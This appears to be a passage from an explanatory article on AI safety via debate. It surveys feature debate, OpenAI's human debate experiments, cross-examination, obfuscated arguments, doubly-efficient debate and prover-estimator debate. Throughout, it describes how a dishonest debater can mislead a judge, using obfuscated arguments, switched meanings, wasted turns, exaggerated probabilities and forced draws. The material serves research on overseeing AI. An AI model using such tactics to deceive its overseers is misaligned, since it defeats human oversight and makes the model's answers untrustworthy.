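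Developers can detect only part of this failure. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that the debates became useless. But they might not notice when a debater who should have admitted ignorance gave a confident answer instead, if the opponent couldn't win by objecting.

### Debates that reveal one fact at a time

Halving is quick because Alice must commit to claims about whole ranges. Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse debates without such claims in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their model, feature debate, the world is a list of features, and the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters state an answer and then take turns revealing one feature each. After N rounds (2N turns), the judge calculates the expected answer given the revealed features, and the debater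 whose answer is closer to it wins.

The debaters can't usefully lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. But they can choose which features to reveal, and the judge treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. Kovařík and Carey measure a debate's error by how far the winning answer is from the truth when both sides play optimally.

N rounds are provably enough if the answer depends on at most N features, since an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, the worst-case error can be 1, the maximum, and for some questions the average error is ½.

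An example with ten lamps and nine rounds shows why. Suppose all ten lamps are on, and the debate is about whether they are. The honest debater reveals nine of them, while the liar talks about lamps in another building. If the judge initially gave each lamp only a 1% chance of being on, the tenth is still in doubt, so the judge puts the chance that all ten are on at 1% without the liar having to prove anything.

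If the question is instead whether the number of lit lamps is odd, and each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, the judge is still at 50% after seeing nine of the ten lamps and learns the answer only from the tenth. For a question like this, an extra round that doesn't improve the judge's accuracy is poor evidence that further rounds won't either.

On the same question, a judge might instead expect nearly every lamp to be off. If all ten are in fact on, the judge is more than 90% sure of the answer before each lamp is revealed and changes sides every time, so whoever speaks last wins. Such a building would almost never come up if the judge's expectations were accurate, but could come up often if they were mistaken.

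The liar can also use up the honest debater's turns. Suppose Bob truthfully reveals that a hotel cancelled Alice's booking, and Alice needs three turns, each presenting one email, to show that the hotel later restored it. In a ten-round debate, three such objections take up nine of her turns and leave one for her own case. For any number of rounds, Kovařík and Carey construct a question in which an honest debater needs that many rounds to explain away a single argument.

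These failures result partly from the model's narrow rules. In a debate with challenges, Alice could ask whoever denies that all the lamps are on to name one that is off, and the judge would only have to look at that lamp. For the odd-or-even question, Alice could state whether each half of the lamps contains an odd number, and Bob could dispute a half. With 64 lamps, feature debate needs 64 rounds, or 128 turns, to guarantee the right answer, while halving needs 12 turns after the opening claim. Kovařík and Carey call broader claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", an especially promising addition to their model. Debate could still fail on questions that nobody can break into checkable parts, or when judges don't hold debaters to what they have said.

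They also suggest testing a debate by running it again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge ends at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, at least one of those verdicts is 20 points or more from the truth. Agreement between the two orders proves little, however. In the odd-or-even debate where each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, the judge ends at 50% in both orders and is no closer to knowing the answer.

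### When a short debate is nearly right

Some feature debates give a good approximation well before the debaters have presented all the evidence. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as in a list of pros and cons, each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. Both debaters do best by using their strongest arguments.

If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose Bob's latest argument halved the odds in Alice's favour to 8 to 1, and two rounds remain. His remaining arguments are no stronger, so he can at most halve the odds twice more, to 2 to 1, and Alice has already won. Kovařík and Carey also bound the effect of evidence that the debate leaves out. If at most 30 features matter, ten rounds have revealed 20, and each side's last argument changed the odds by a factor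 of 1.1, the remaining ten features could change them by a factor of at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Without a limit on the number of relevant features, the losing side might have many weak arguments left.

A short debate can also work when each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. Kovařík and Carey let each turn reveal only one binary digit of a feature, so the judge first learns which half of its range a value lies in, then which quarter. If the features together can change the answer by at most L, their proof shows that after 1 + 2 + … + n rounds the error is at most L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹. With L equal to 1, that is 0.19 after ten rounds and 0.006 after 55. They state a simpler bound for N rounds, L divided by 2 to the power ⌊√N⌋, but the last step of the proof doesn't establish it for every N. The result depends on knowing in advance that the later features matter little, so it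 doesn't apply to the odd-or-even question, where the last lamp matters as much as the first.

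## Recursive debates between people, and arguments too large to check

In the prime-counting debate, every claim is precise and Bob always knows which half is false. A team at OpenAI found that neither condition reliably held when people debated ordinary questions. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's experiments in the second half of 2019. People who understood a problem stood in for advanced AI systems, and people who didn't understand it judged the debates. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other tried to win with a worse one.

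The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

At first, the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judges with others who had seen only the question (depth 0) or a single explanation of a right or wrong answer (depth 1). But the workers rushed, so the team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

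The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. If honesty has the advantage the theory predicts, that advantage should be obvious without careful statistics. This change made testing new rules faster, but the experiments no longer measured how much each added turn improves accuracy.

When debaters argued in free text, extra turns gave the dishonest debater more chances to dodge. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021) that careful reading wouldn't solve this. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows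 no physics can't tell which mistake to look into. The physicists can tell, so the rules should make use of what they know.

### Descending into one claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the purpose of recursive debate with an everyday example. A programmer defends a complicated code change by citing a library's documentation. A reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

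Barnes and colleagues wrote rules that force a debate to narrow in this way:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each supports their position with two to four smaller claims, and neither sees the other's argument first.
2. Both then object to any part of the other's argument, again simultaneously. An objection can attack a smaller claim or the way the claims fit together.
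3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. The debate descends into one challenged objection. The debaters return to step 1 and argue only about that objection and the claim it attacks.
5. If nobody challenges an objection, or the debate has reached its limit on descents, the judge decides the current dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues call each pass through these steps a "round", but it contains four turns: an argument and a set of objections from each side. A debate with two descents therefore has three passes and 12 turns. Each statement is limited to 250 characters, so the last pass is about 1,000 characters long however deep the debate goes. The judge reads earlier passes only for context.

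The rules didn't specify who chooses the objection in step 4. During testing, the team let the dishonest debater choose, so that the rules would have to work even then.

### What the judge takes on trust

At each descent, the judge lets a small dispute settle a larger one. Suppose Alice supports her answer with three claims, Bob contests the second, and Alice wins that dispute. Her answer is right only if the first and third claims are also true and all three together imply it. The judge has checked none of this and, as with any unchallenged claim, relies on Bob to have attacked the weakest point he could find. A second descent makes the judge rely on Bob's choice twice.

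Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. A judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on and decide the debate on a single clear lie. The assumption was true in the experiments but may be false when two AI systems are training. Honesty can still be the best strategy if judges follow the instruction, but a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model no credit for becoming somewhat more honest.

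The judge also has to interpret concessions. If a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was supposed to assume that each objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues doubted this. For example, an honest debater might have an 80% chance of defeating a minor objection but a 90% chance of winning the debate if she concedes it. She should concede, even though the objection is probably wrong.

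In July 2020, Christiano told abramdemski that under newer rules, debaters returned to the larger dispute after settling the smaller one and could then revise their arguments. He said a debater who had made an indefensible claim about the larger question would eventually be penalized for it.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Short, narrow claims turned out to be ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the tub overflow.

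"Its displacement" can mean the underwater volume of the ice alone, which increases without spilling water because the ice only takes up space that the air had filled. It can also mean the underwater volume of ice and air together, which would make water spill if it increased, but it doesn't. The dishonest debater says she meant the ice alone when the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when he attacks the claim about spilling. Each descent removes context, which makes such a switch harder for the judge to notice.

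Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need, but this is impossible because an opponent can take the argument in too many directions. Christiano discussed the problem with Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater who doesn't know what happened later. The suggestion became cross-examination, in which the program saves a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant.

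In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If the copy says "ice only", the honest debater attacks the claim about spilling, and if it says "ice and air", he attacks the claim that displacement increases.

The copy could also answer at random. The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and quote any of the answers. If each answer is a coin toss, ten answers will include a contradiction 99.8% of the time. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes an answer.

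People can't be copied, so the team needed substitutes for copying. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can replay the debate from the original statement. This works only if both debaters act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In another, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.

In theory, cross-examination lets a debate settle harder questions. The halving procedure works for a program with 20 bits of memory because Alice can state the entire memory at each midpoint. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, she can give only a vague description, and Bob may not be able to tell which half is wrong. With cross-examination, he can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any bit of the memory at any step of the program. The copy's answers can't depend on what was said later in the debate, so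 Alice is as committed to them as if she had written out the entire computation.

If both debaters play perfectly, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used a form of cross-examination to reduce how much the judge has to read.

It is less clear whether AI systems would learn to play this way. A dishonest debater benefits from giving answers that its own copies will repeat but that its opponent, also a copy of the same model, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium. If so, the usual argument for debate, that both players are honest in equilibrium, doesn't directly apply.

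### More failures and more rules

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how the rules had changed by December 2020. Most changes were responses to a particular way of cheating.

| Failure | New rule |
|---|---|
| Every supporting claim is true, but together they suggest a false conclusion. | A debater can descend into the question of which answer the claims support. |
| A claim such as "the king of France is bald" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. | The judge decides which of two answers is better. |
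| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question. | Choosing where to descend costs points. |
| A debater wins by exaggerating a probability. | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are. |

The penalty for descending gives debaters a reason to stop. To use invented numbers, suppose a debater loses one point for each descent and earns 20 for exposing a flaw. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can descend ten times and still gain 10 points. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses a point each time and finds nothing. The debate ends when neither side expects to gain from more argument.

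The scoring rule matters when nobody is certain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, exaggerating lowers the expected score, because the gain when the claim is true is about 260 times smaller than the loss when it is false.

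Barnes and Christiano also became more selective about judges, accepting people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to assess the final pass.

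### A thousand steps and one mistake

None of these rules solved a problem that had already appeared in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a moving fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

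Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when it has so many steps that even an opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't find the faulty one. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A fast test proves that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows that Alice is wrong because he has run a primality test, but he would have to factor the number to know which range to contest. If each range is equally likely to contain the factor, he finds the false claim one time in a thousand. Otherwise, the debate continues on a true claim and Alice wins.

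The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest Alice may also need 1,000 steps, and a dishonest Bob can claim that one of them is wrong but that he doesn't know which. Suppose the judge thinks this 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one error. Checking a random step and finding it correct raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.03%.

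Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA-2048 argument would defeat a real debate, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that his test is much easier to check than Alice's 1,000 ranges. They were more worried about arguments that look ordinary. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a relevant smaller claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that this claim is true and that it implies her answer, then supports each of those two points in the same way. Eventually she either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to prove what she wants.

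As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments could look similar. In two examples, the honest side's argument had reached 20 or 30 claims before it was fully written out, and in one of them the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims, the chance that all are true is only 74%.

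The evidence that people can do this routinely is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had built and inspected some of these arguments, but hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. A flaw that escapes one physicist may be obvious to another, so the physics examples are weaker evidence than the mathematical ones.

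### Why more depth doesn't help

If Bob contests one of the 999 true claims about RSA-2048, going deeper into that claim can't lead him to the error, which is in a part of the argument that the debate has already left. Alice can support a true claim with other true claims, so Bob could continue for 100 turns and find nothing.

Splitting the argument more gradually doesn't help either, as Barnes and Christiano show with an example from formal logic. There, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Alice wants to prove F, which is false. She chooses a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false as far as either debater knows, and makes two claims:

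- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these imply F. If A is false, the first claim is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong. Exactly one claim is therefore false, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can split both claims again with new statements that nobody can settle, which gives four claims and still only one error. Each added level halves Bob's chance of reaching the false claim, so after ten levels there are 1,024 claims and his chance is 1 in 1,024.

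Counting can fail in the same way. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate most large ones. Suppose both debaters happen to know the true total for one enormous range, and Alice claims eight too many. If her estimates are good, she can spread the excess evenly, so that after three halvings her count for each part is about one too high. After that, each halving leaves the error in only one half, and Bob can't tell which. If it takes another 17 halvings to reach a range he can count, he has to guess correctly 17 times in a row, and his chance of doing so is about one in 131,000.

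Bob may have a strong independent reason to reject Alice's conclusion, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. But once the debate has moved into the details of her argument, the judge decides only the small claim at the end. Barnes and colleagues didn't want the judge to compare the two cases as a whole, because a judge who doesn't understand the subject can't do that reliably.

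An expert's knowledge also often has the wrong form for a debate. A physicist may have learned from hundreds of problems that arguments from energy work better than arguments from forces. She could be right to trust this without having a step-by-step argument to show a layperson. In principle, she could split her past problems into halves and defend a success rate for each half, but she won't remember all the problems.

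Even a draw helps a dishonest debater. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force a draw, and Barnes told Filan that debates that always end in draws would be useless for training.

The PSPACE and NEXP results avoid this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find any error. If the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA. These are problems for which someone can write out a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time, using coin tosses if needed. On this analysis, the judge needs only one statement from Alice, and later turns no longer let the judge settle harder classes of question.

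### Attempts at repair

Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest argument can have all the features that make an obfuscated argument look suspicious. It can be long, depend on many claims all being true, and differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. For example, an honest debater who found the answer by intuition still has to construct a different argument for the judge. A judge who rejects arguments with these features may therefore reject honest ones.

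The debaters could instead argue about whether an argument is obfuscated, but the expert's reason for suspecting obfuscation may just be that similar approaches have usually gone wrong, which the judge can't easily check.

A commenter suggested making both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that either could quote an unsupported passage. This works when the arguments are short enough to write out. But Barnes and Christiano note that in that case, developers could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate human judges check every step.

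Checking random steps also works for arguments that can survive a few mistakes. Suppose a conclusion has 1,000 supporting steps and can be wrong only if at least 100 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is wrong, 30 random checks would find an error about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this robust or by ones short enough to check in full.

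*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that Bob test whether Alice can know what she claims. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and show the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy says that none of the ranges contains a factor, Bob can reveal the factor and win. But he can't always make such a question, because some cryptographic puzzles are as hard to create with a known solution as they are to solve. The copy might also say "I don't know", which counts against Alice only if the new question is no harder than the original, and the proposal has no general way to establish that.

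Barnes and Christiano looked to a different method, imitative generalisation, for knowledge that comes from experience. Barnes explained it to Filan with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photographs is standing in snow, a model may learn to recognise snow instead of huskies. Imitative generalisation would have the model write instructions for identifying breeds. People would label the photographs using the instructions and also judge how plausible the instructions were, so "huskies look like wolves" would beat "huskies are pictures with snow". Barnes said nobody had a version that seemed likely to work in practice. The instructions would have to be about as easy to optimise as a neural network and still make sense to a person.

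Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) describes obfuscated arguments as an open problem. Prover-estimator debate, published two months later, is designed to make them a losing strategy. Alice's opponent assigns probabilities to her claims, so he no longer has to find the false one.

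## Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that the honest debater can always win, but their proof sets no limit on how much computing this takes. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps. Halving settles a dispute about such a program in about 200 turns, but an honest Alice has to state what the memory contains halfway through, and she may have to run the program that far to find out. Obfuscated arguments work for the same reason, because refuting them would take far more computing power than Bob has.

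*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) sets a stricter standard. The honest debater must be able to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power while doing work that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The judge must do much less work than either debater.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Suppose an AI system drafts long legal contracts. A human has to judge whether each clause means what the client wants, and one misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer would have to read every word to be sure a contract is right, which takes too long to do for every draft during training.

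The formal model splits such a task between a machine, M, and an oracle. M follows instructions such as "check every clause, then check that no two clauses conflict". Whenever the instructions call for human judgement, M consults the oracle, which answers yes or no in one step. Nobody can inspect how the oracle reaches its answers. In this section, a query is one question to the oracle, and T is the number of steps M takes.

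When a debater queries the oracle, the AI system predicts what a person would answer, whereas a person actually answers the judge's queries. Only the judge's queries take up human time, so the aim is to keep their number small however large T becomes. The model assumes that the debaters predict human answers accurately, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' ability.

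The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any correct answer to a PSPACE problem. But his result applies to computations with an exact mathematical definition, which the fairness of a contract doesn't have, and it fails when the computation consults an oracle. The 2018 debate theorem, with two debaters, still holds in that case.

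### When people always agree

Take a small computation: are at least two of three medical studies flawed? M asks the oracle about each study, counts the flawed ones and gives an answer. Suppose for now that everyone agrees on which studies are flawed. The debate with cross-examination goes as follows:

1. Alice writes out every step. Study 1 is flawed, study 2 is flawed, study 3 is sound, the count is two, and the answer is yes.
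2. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, such as the one about study 2.
3. The judge asks a person whether study 2 is flawed. If it is, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

This debate has two turns and one query. It would still have two turns and one query if there were a million studies.

In general, the honest debater does O(T log T) work, and the judge needs only a constant number of queries. The honest debater always wins. If Alice is honest, she only has to run M once and record what happens. If Bob is honest, he runs M himself and looks for an error in Alice's record.

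Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also give a version that uses halving instead of cross-examination. The debaters do the same amount of work and the number of queries is still O(1), but the number of turns grows with log T, and the judge has to read the machine's entire memory at each halving. For a million steps, the debate takes 41 turns with halving and two with cross-examination.

Obfuscated arguments don't work here because Alice can't leave any step unexplained. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factor in some enormous range, she would have to write out a division for every candidate factor, which no computer could do. An honest debater can write out the steps of a fast primality test instead.

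Alice can also choose the method herself. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice proposes a plan for reviewing the studies, justifies it and carries it out, and Bob may dispute any step. The bounds stay the same, but they don't include the work of finding the plan. They also apply only if people could have checked the whole argument given enough time, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI system that reaches a correct answer by reasoning nobody could follow.

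### When people disagree

Suppose instead that a randomly chosen rater has a 75% chance of calling each of the three studies flawed. M asks one rater about each study, so at least two of the three ratings will be "flawed" about 84% of the time. Alice claims that this probability is at least two thirds.

If Alice simply wrote out three ratings, she could choose the ones that suited her, just as she chose 64 heads in a row for the robot. The protocol for random computations takes that choice away from her. At every step:

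1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is "yes", given the answers so far.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part of the sum.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer at this step is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob either lets the step stand or ends the debate by disputing Alice's probability.

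If Bob disputes a step, the judge puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who answer "yes" is close to the probability she stated. If Bob disputes nothing, the judge accepts the computation's final answer. Here is one way the debate about the three studies could go:

| Study | Alice's probability of "flawed" | Number from Bob's copy | Number from Alice's copy | Sum without whole part | Rating |
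|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.19 | Flawed |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.92 | Sound |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.13 | Flawed |

Two ratings are "flawed", so Alice wins without any query. Neither debater can bias the ratings alone, because the sum is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is. An honest Alice would still lose by chance about 16% of the time in this example. By the theorem, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob. Developers can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

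Now suppose the true probability of a "flawed" rating is 35% for each study, so two or more "flawed" ratings come up only 28% of the time. If Alice still says 75%, Bob disputes it and the raters prove him right. She could instead exaggerate each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for Bob to dispute, but that would raise her overall chance by less than 0.2 points.

In other computations, tiny errors add up. Suppose a plan needs the approval of all 1,000 reviewers. It is certain to pass if every reviewer is certain to approve, but it passes only 37% of the time if each one independently approves with probability 99.9%. A dishonest debater could therefore change the outcome with lies too small for anyone to notice at any single step.

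The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if every probability in the oracle changes by at most some small amount, the probability that M answers "yes" must change by less than K times that amount. K can be 2 for the three studies, but it has to be more than 600 for the 1,000 reviewers.

The honest debater then does O(K²T log T) work, and the judge needs O(K²) queries. The debate can take 2T turns, because Alice's probability at each step may depend on earlier answers, so she can't state all the probabilities at the start. The judge saves human time only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. With the reviewers, K² is about 400,000, so asking all 1,000 of them would take far less effort.

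The constant factor is also very large. To settle a dispute, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 ratings, where d is 150K. With K equal to 2, that is about 80 million ratings for one study, while M itself needs only three. The theorem describes how the required resources grow for very long computations, so it does not indicate how many raters a practical experiment would need. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked a slightly different version of the proof, with different constants, in the proof assistant Lean 4.

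### Whether the judge needs a second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth. They look for protocols in which a single model convinces the judge.

No such protocol can work for every computation that consults an oracle. If an outcome depends on all 1,000 answers being right and one is wrong, a judge without Bob would have to check nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its outcome stays the same if a fraction ε of the answers change. A liar must then falsify more than that fraction to change the outcome, so the judge can catch the lie with random checks. In the version with the fewest queries, the judge makes O(1/ε) of them, or on the order of 100 if the computation tolerates 1% errors. This version is secure only against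 provers with limited computing power.

They argue that robustness is natural, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on one person's answer means little. That is reasonable for a review of many studies, but less so for a contract in which one comma matters and Bob's ability to find it is useful. Their objection about equal capabilities also doesn't apply to the doubly-efficient theorems, which allow the dishonest debater unlimited computing power. It applies more to the next protocol.

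### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work. A programmer defending a code change, for example, would have to document every part of it thoroughly enough to answer any criticism in advance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to recursive debate, in which Alice expands only one part of her argument at a time. Bob, the estimator, now assigns probabilities instead of choosing which part she expands, and Alice, the prover, has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

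1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A program picks one combination at random according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether the larger claim would be true in that case. Alice scores points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
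5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the last claim, and the program scores Alice against Bob's probability for it in the same way.

Alice also receives a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. After that, Bob loses whatever Alice gains. A debate that goes down d levels takes 2d + 3 turns: the answer, Bob's first estimate, two turns at each level and Alice's last choice.

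Alice's false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, now with ten ranges instead of 1,000, shows how this deals with obfuscation. Bob has run a primality test, so he puts the claim's probability at 0%.

Neither debater knows which range contains the factor, so Bob says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is 0%. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from comparing the two. She then picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero.

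If she splits that range into ten, Bob gives each part a 99% chance of containing no factor. If she splits each part into ten again, he gives each smaller part a 99.9% chance. He never has to find the factor, and Alice can gain only if she knows more than he does about where it is.

The main theorem extends this to any strategy Alice might use. For each one, there is a Bob whose probabilities Alice can't tell from the truth on average, and who doesn't need too much more computing power than she does. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely. His probabilities are adjusted whenever Alice can distinguish them from the truth, and only a limited number of adjustments are needed. But each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

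Bob also has to know what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He said the result wouldn't hold if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

### When a true argument loses

Bob's method of spreading doubt also works against some true arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct ten-step proof and Bob dishonestly says that its conclusion has a 0% chance of being true. He can again say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives each step a 90% chance of being correct, when it should be 100%. Alice can pick any step and show that his probability is wrong, but she gains only 0.1, even though his claim about the conclusion is completely false.

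Bob gave the same probabilities here as for the ten ranges. The protocol can't distinguish this true argument from a false one, and it favours rejecting both.

A different kind of argument would protect Alice. Suppose three tests support her conclusion, which holds if at least two of them are reliable, and all three are. If Bob says the conclusion has a 0% chance of being true, he has to claim that at most one test is reliable. If he treats the tests equally, he can give each at most a 33% chance of being reliable. Alice picks one, says his estimate is too low, and gains at least 0.67.

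The stability condition measures this difference. Start with the correct answers to the sub-claims, and suppose that each has at most a probability e of being changed, in any pattern. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρe. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument:

- **Three reliable tests, of which two are enough:** ρ is 1.5. Changing two tests chosen at random always overturns the conclusion, and each test changes with probability 2/3.
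- **A majority of studies, when two thirds say a drug works:** ρ is 4. Overturning the majority means changing a quarter of the favourable studies.
- **A proof whose ten steps must all be right:** ρ is 10. Changing one step chosen at random is always enough.

If Bob lies about a claim, stability means he must also be wrong about at least one sub-claim, by at least 1/ρ of the original error. Because the error can shrink this way at each level, the scoring rule multiplies the points at stake by ρ each time. Alice, who is honest, follows Bob's largest error down the levels until either he admits the truth, contradicting what he said before, or a person decides the last claim.

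Only an honest Alice needs a stable argument. If an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still prevent a dishonest Alice from benefiting, so developers lose some correct answers but don't reward false ones. Alice needs just one stable argument for her answer, but she has to be able to answer every sub-claim in it correctly.

The July 2026 revision changed the definition. The first version measured changes in each sub-claim's probability conditional on other sub-claims, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and replaced the conditional probabilities with overall probabilities.

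### What each extra level costs

An honest Alice earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on questions that meet these conditions. If ρ is 2 and the debate has three levels, that is 0.0625. If Alice's answers are right only 60% of the time, Bob can hold her average to about 0.0375. Training has to detect this difference of 0.025. With ten levels, the difference is only about 0.0002.

Developers need about ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, because the points at stake at the top are so small. Choosing sub-claims at random in an ordinary recursive debate is worse, because with ten sub-claims at each level it takes about 10ᵈ debates to find a single error. The table leaves out constant factors.

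| Levels | Turns per debate | Debates if ρ = 2 | Debates if ρ = 4 | Debates with random choice among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 13 | 32 | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 23 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 10 billion |

Bob's estimates also have to be more precise. His work is O(m · 8ᵐ · n · d²/η²), counted mostly in calls to Alice's strategy. Here m is the number of sub-claims at each level, n is the length of the question and η is the average profit he may let a dishonest Alice make. Since η has to shrink along with Alice's reward, every added level multiplies this bound by at least ρ². The factor 8ᵐ comes from considering every combination of sub-claims. It is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can't make an argument stable just by adding many independent tests at one level.

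For the ten-step proof, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, and the advantage over random choice disappears. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future protocols could require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use probabilities for claims that rest on evidence.

The guarantee of mostly correct answers is for an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response. Training would also have to follow this order, which in practice suggests updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the score in any one debate can favour the wrong side.

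### How often stable arguments exist

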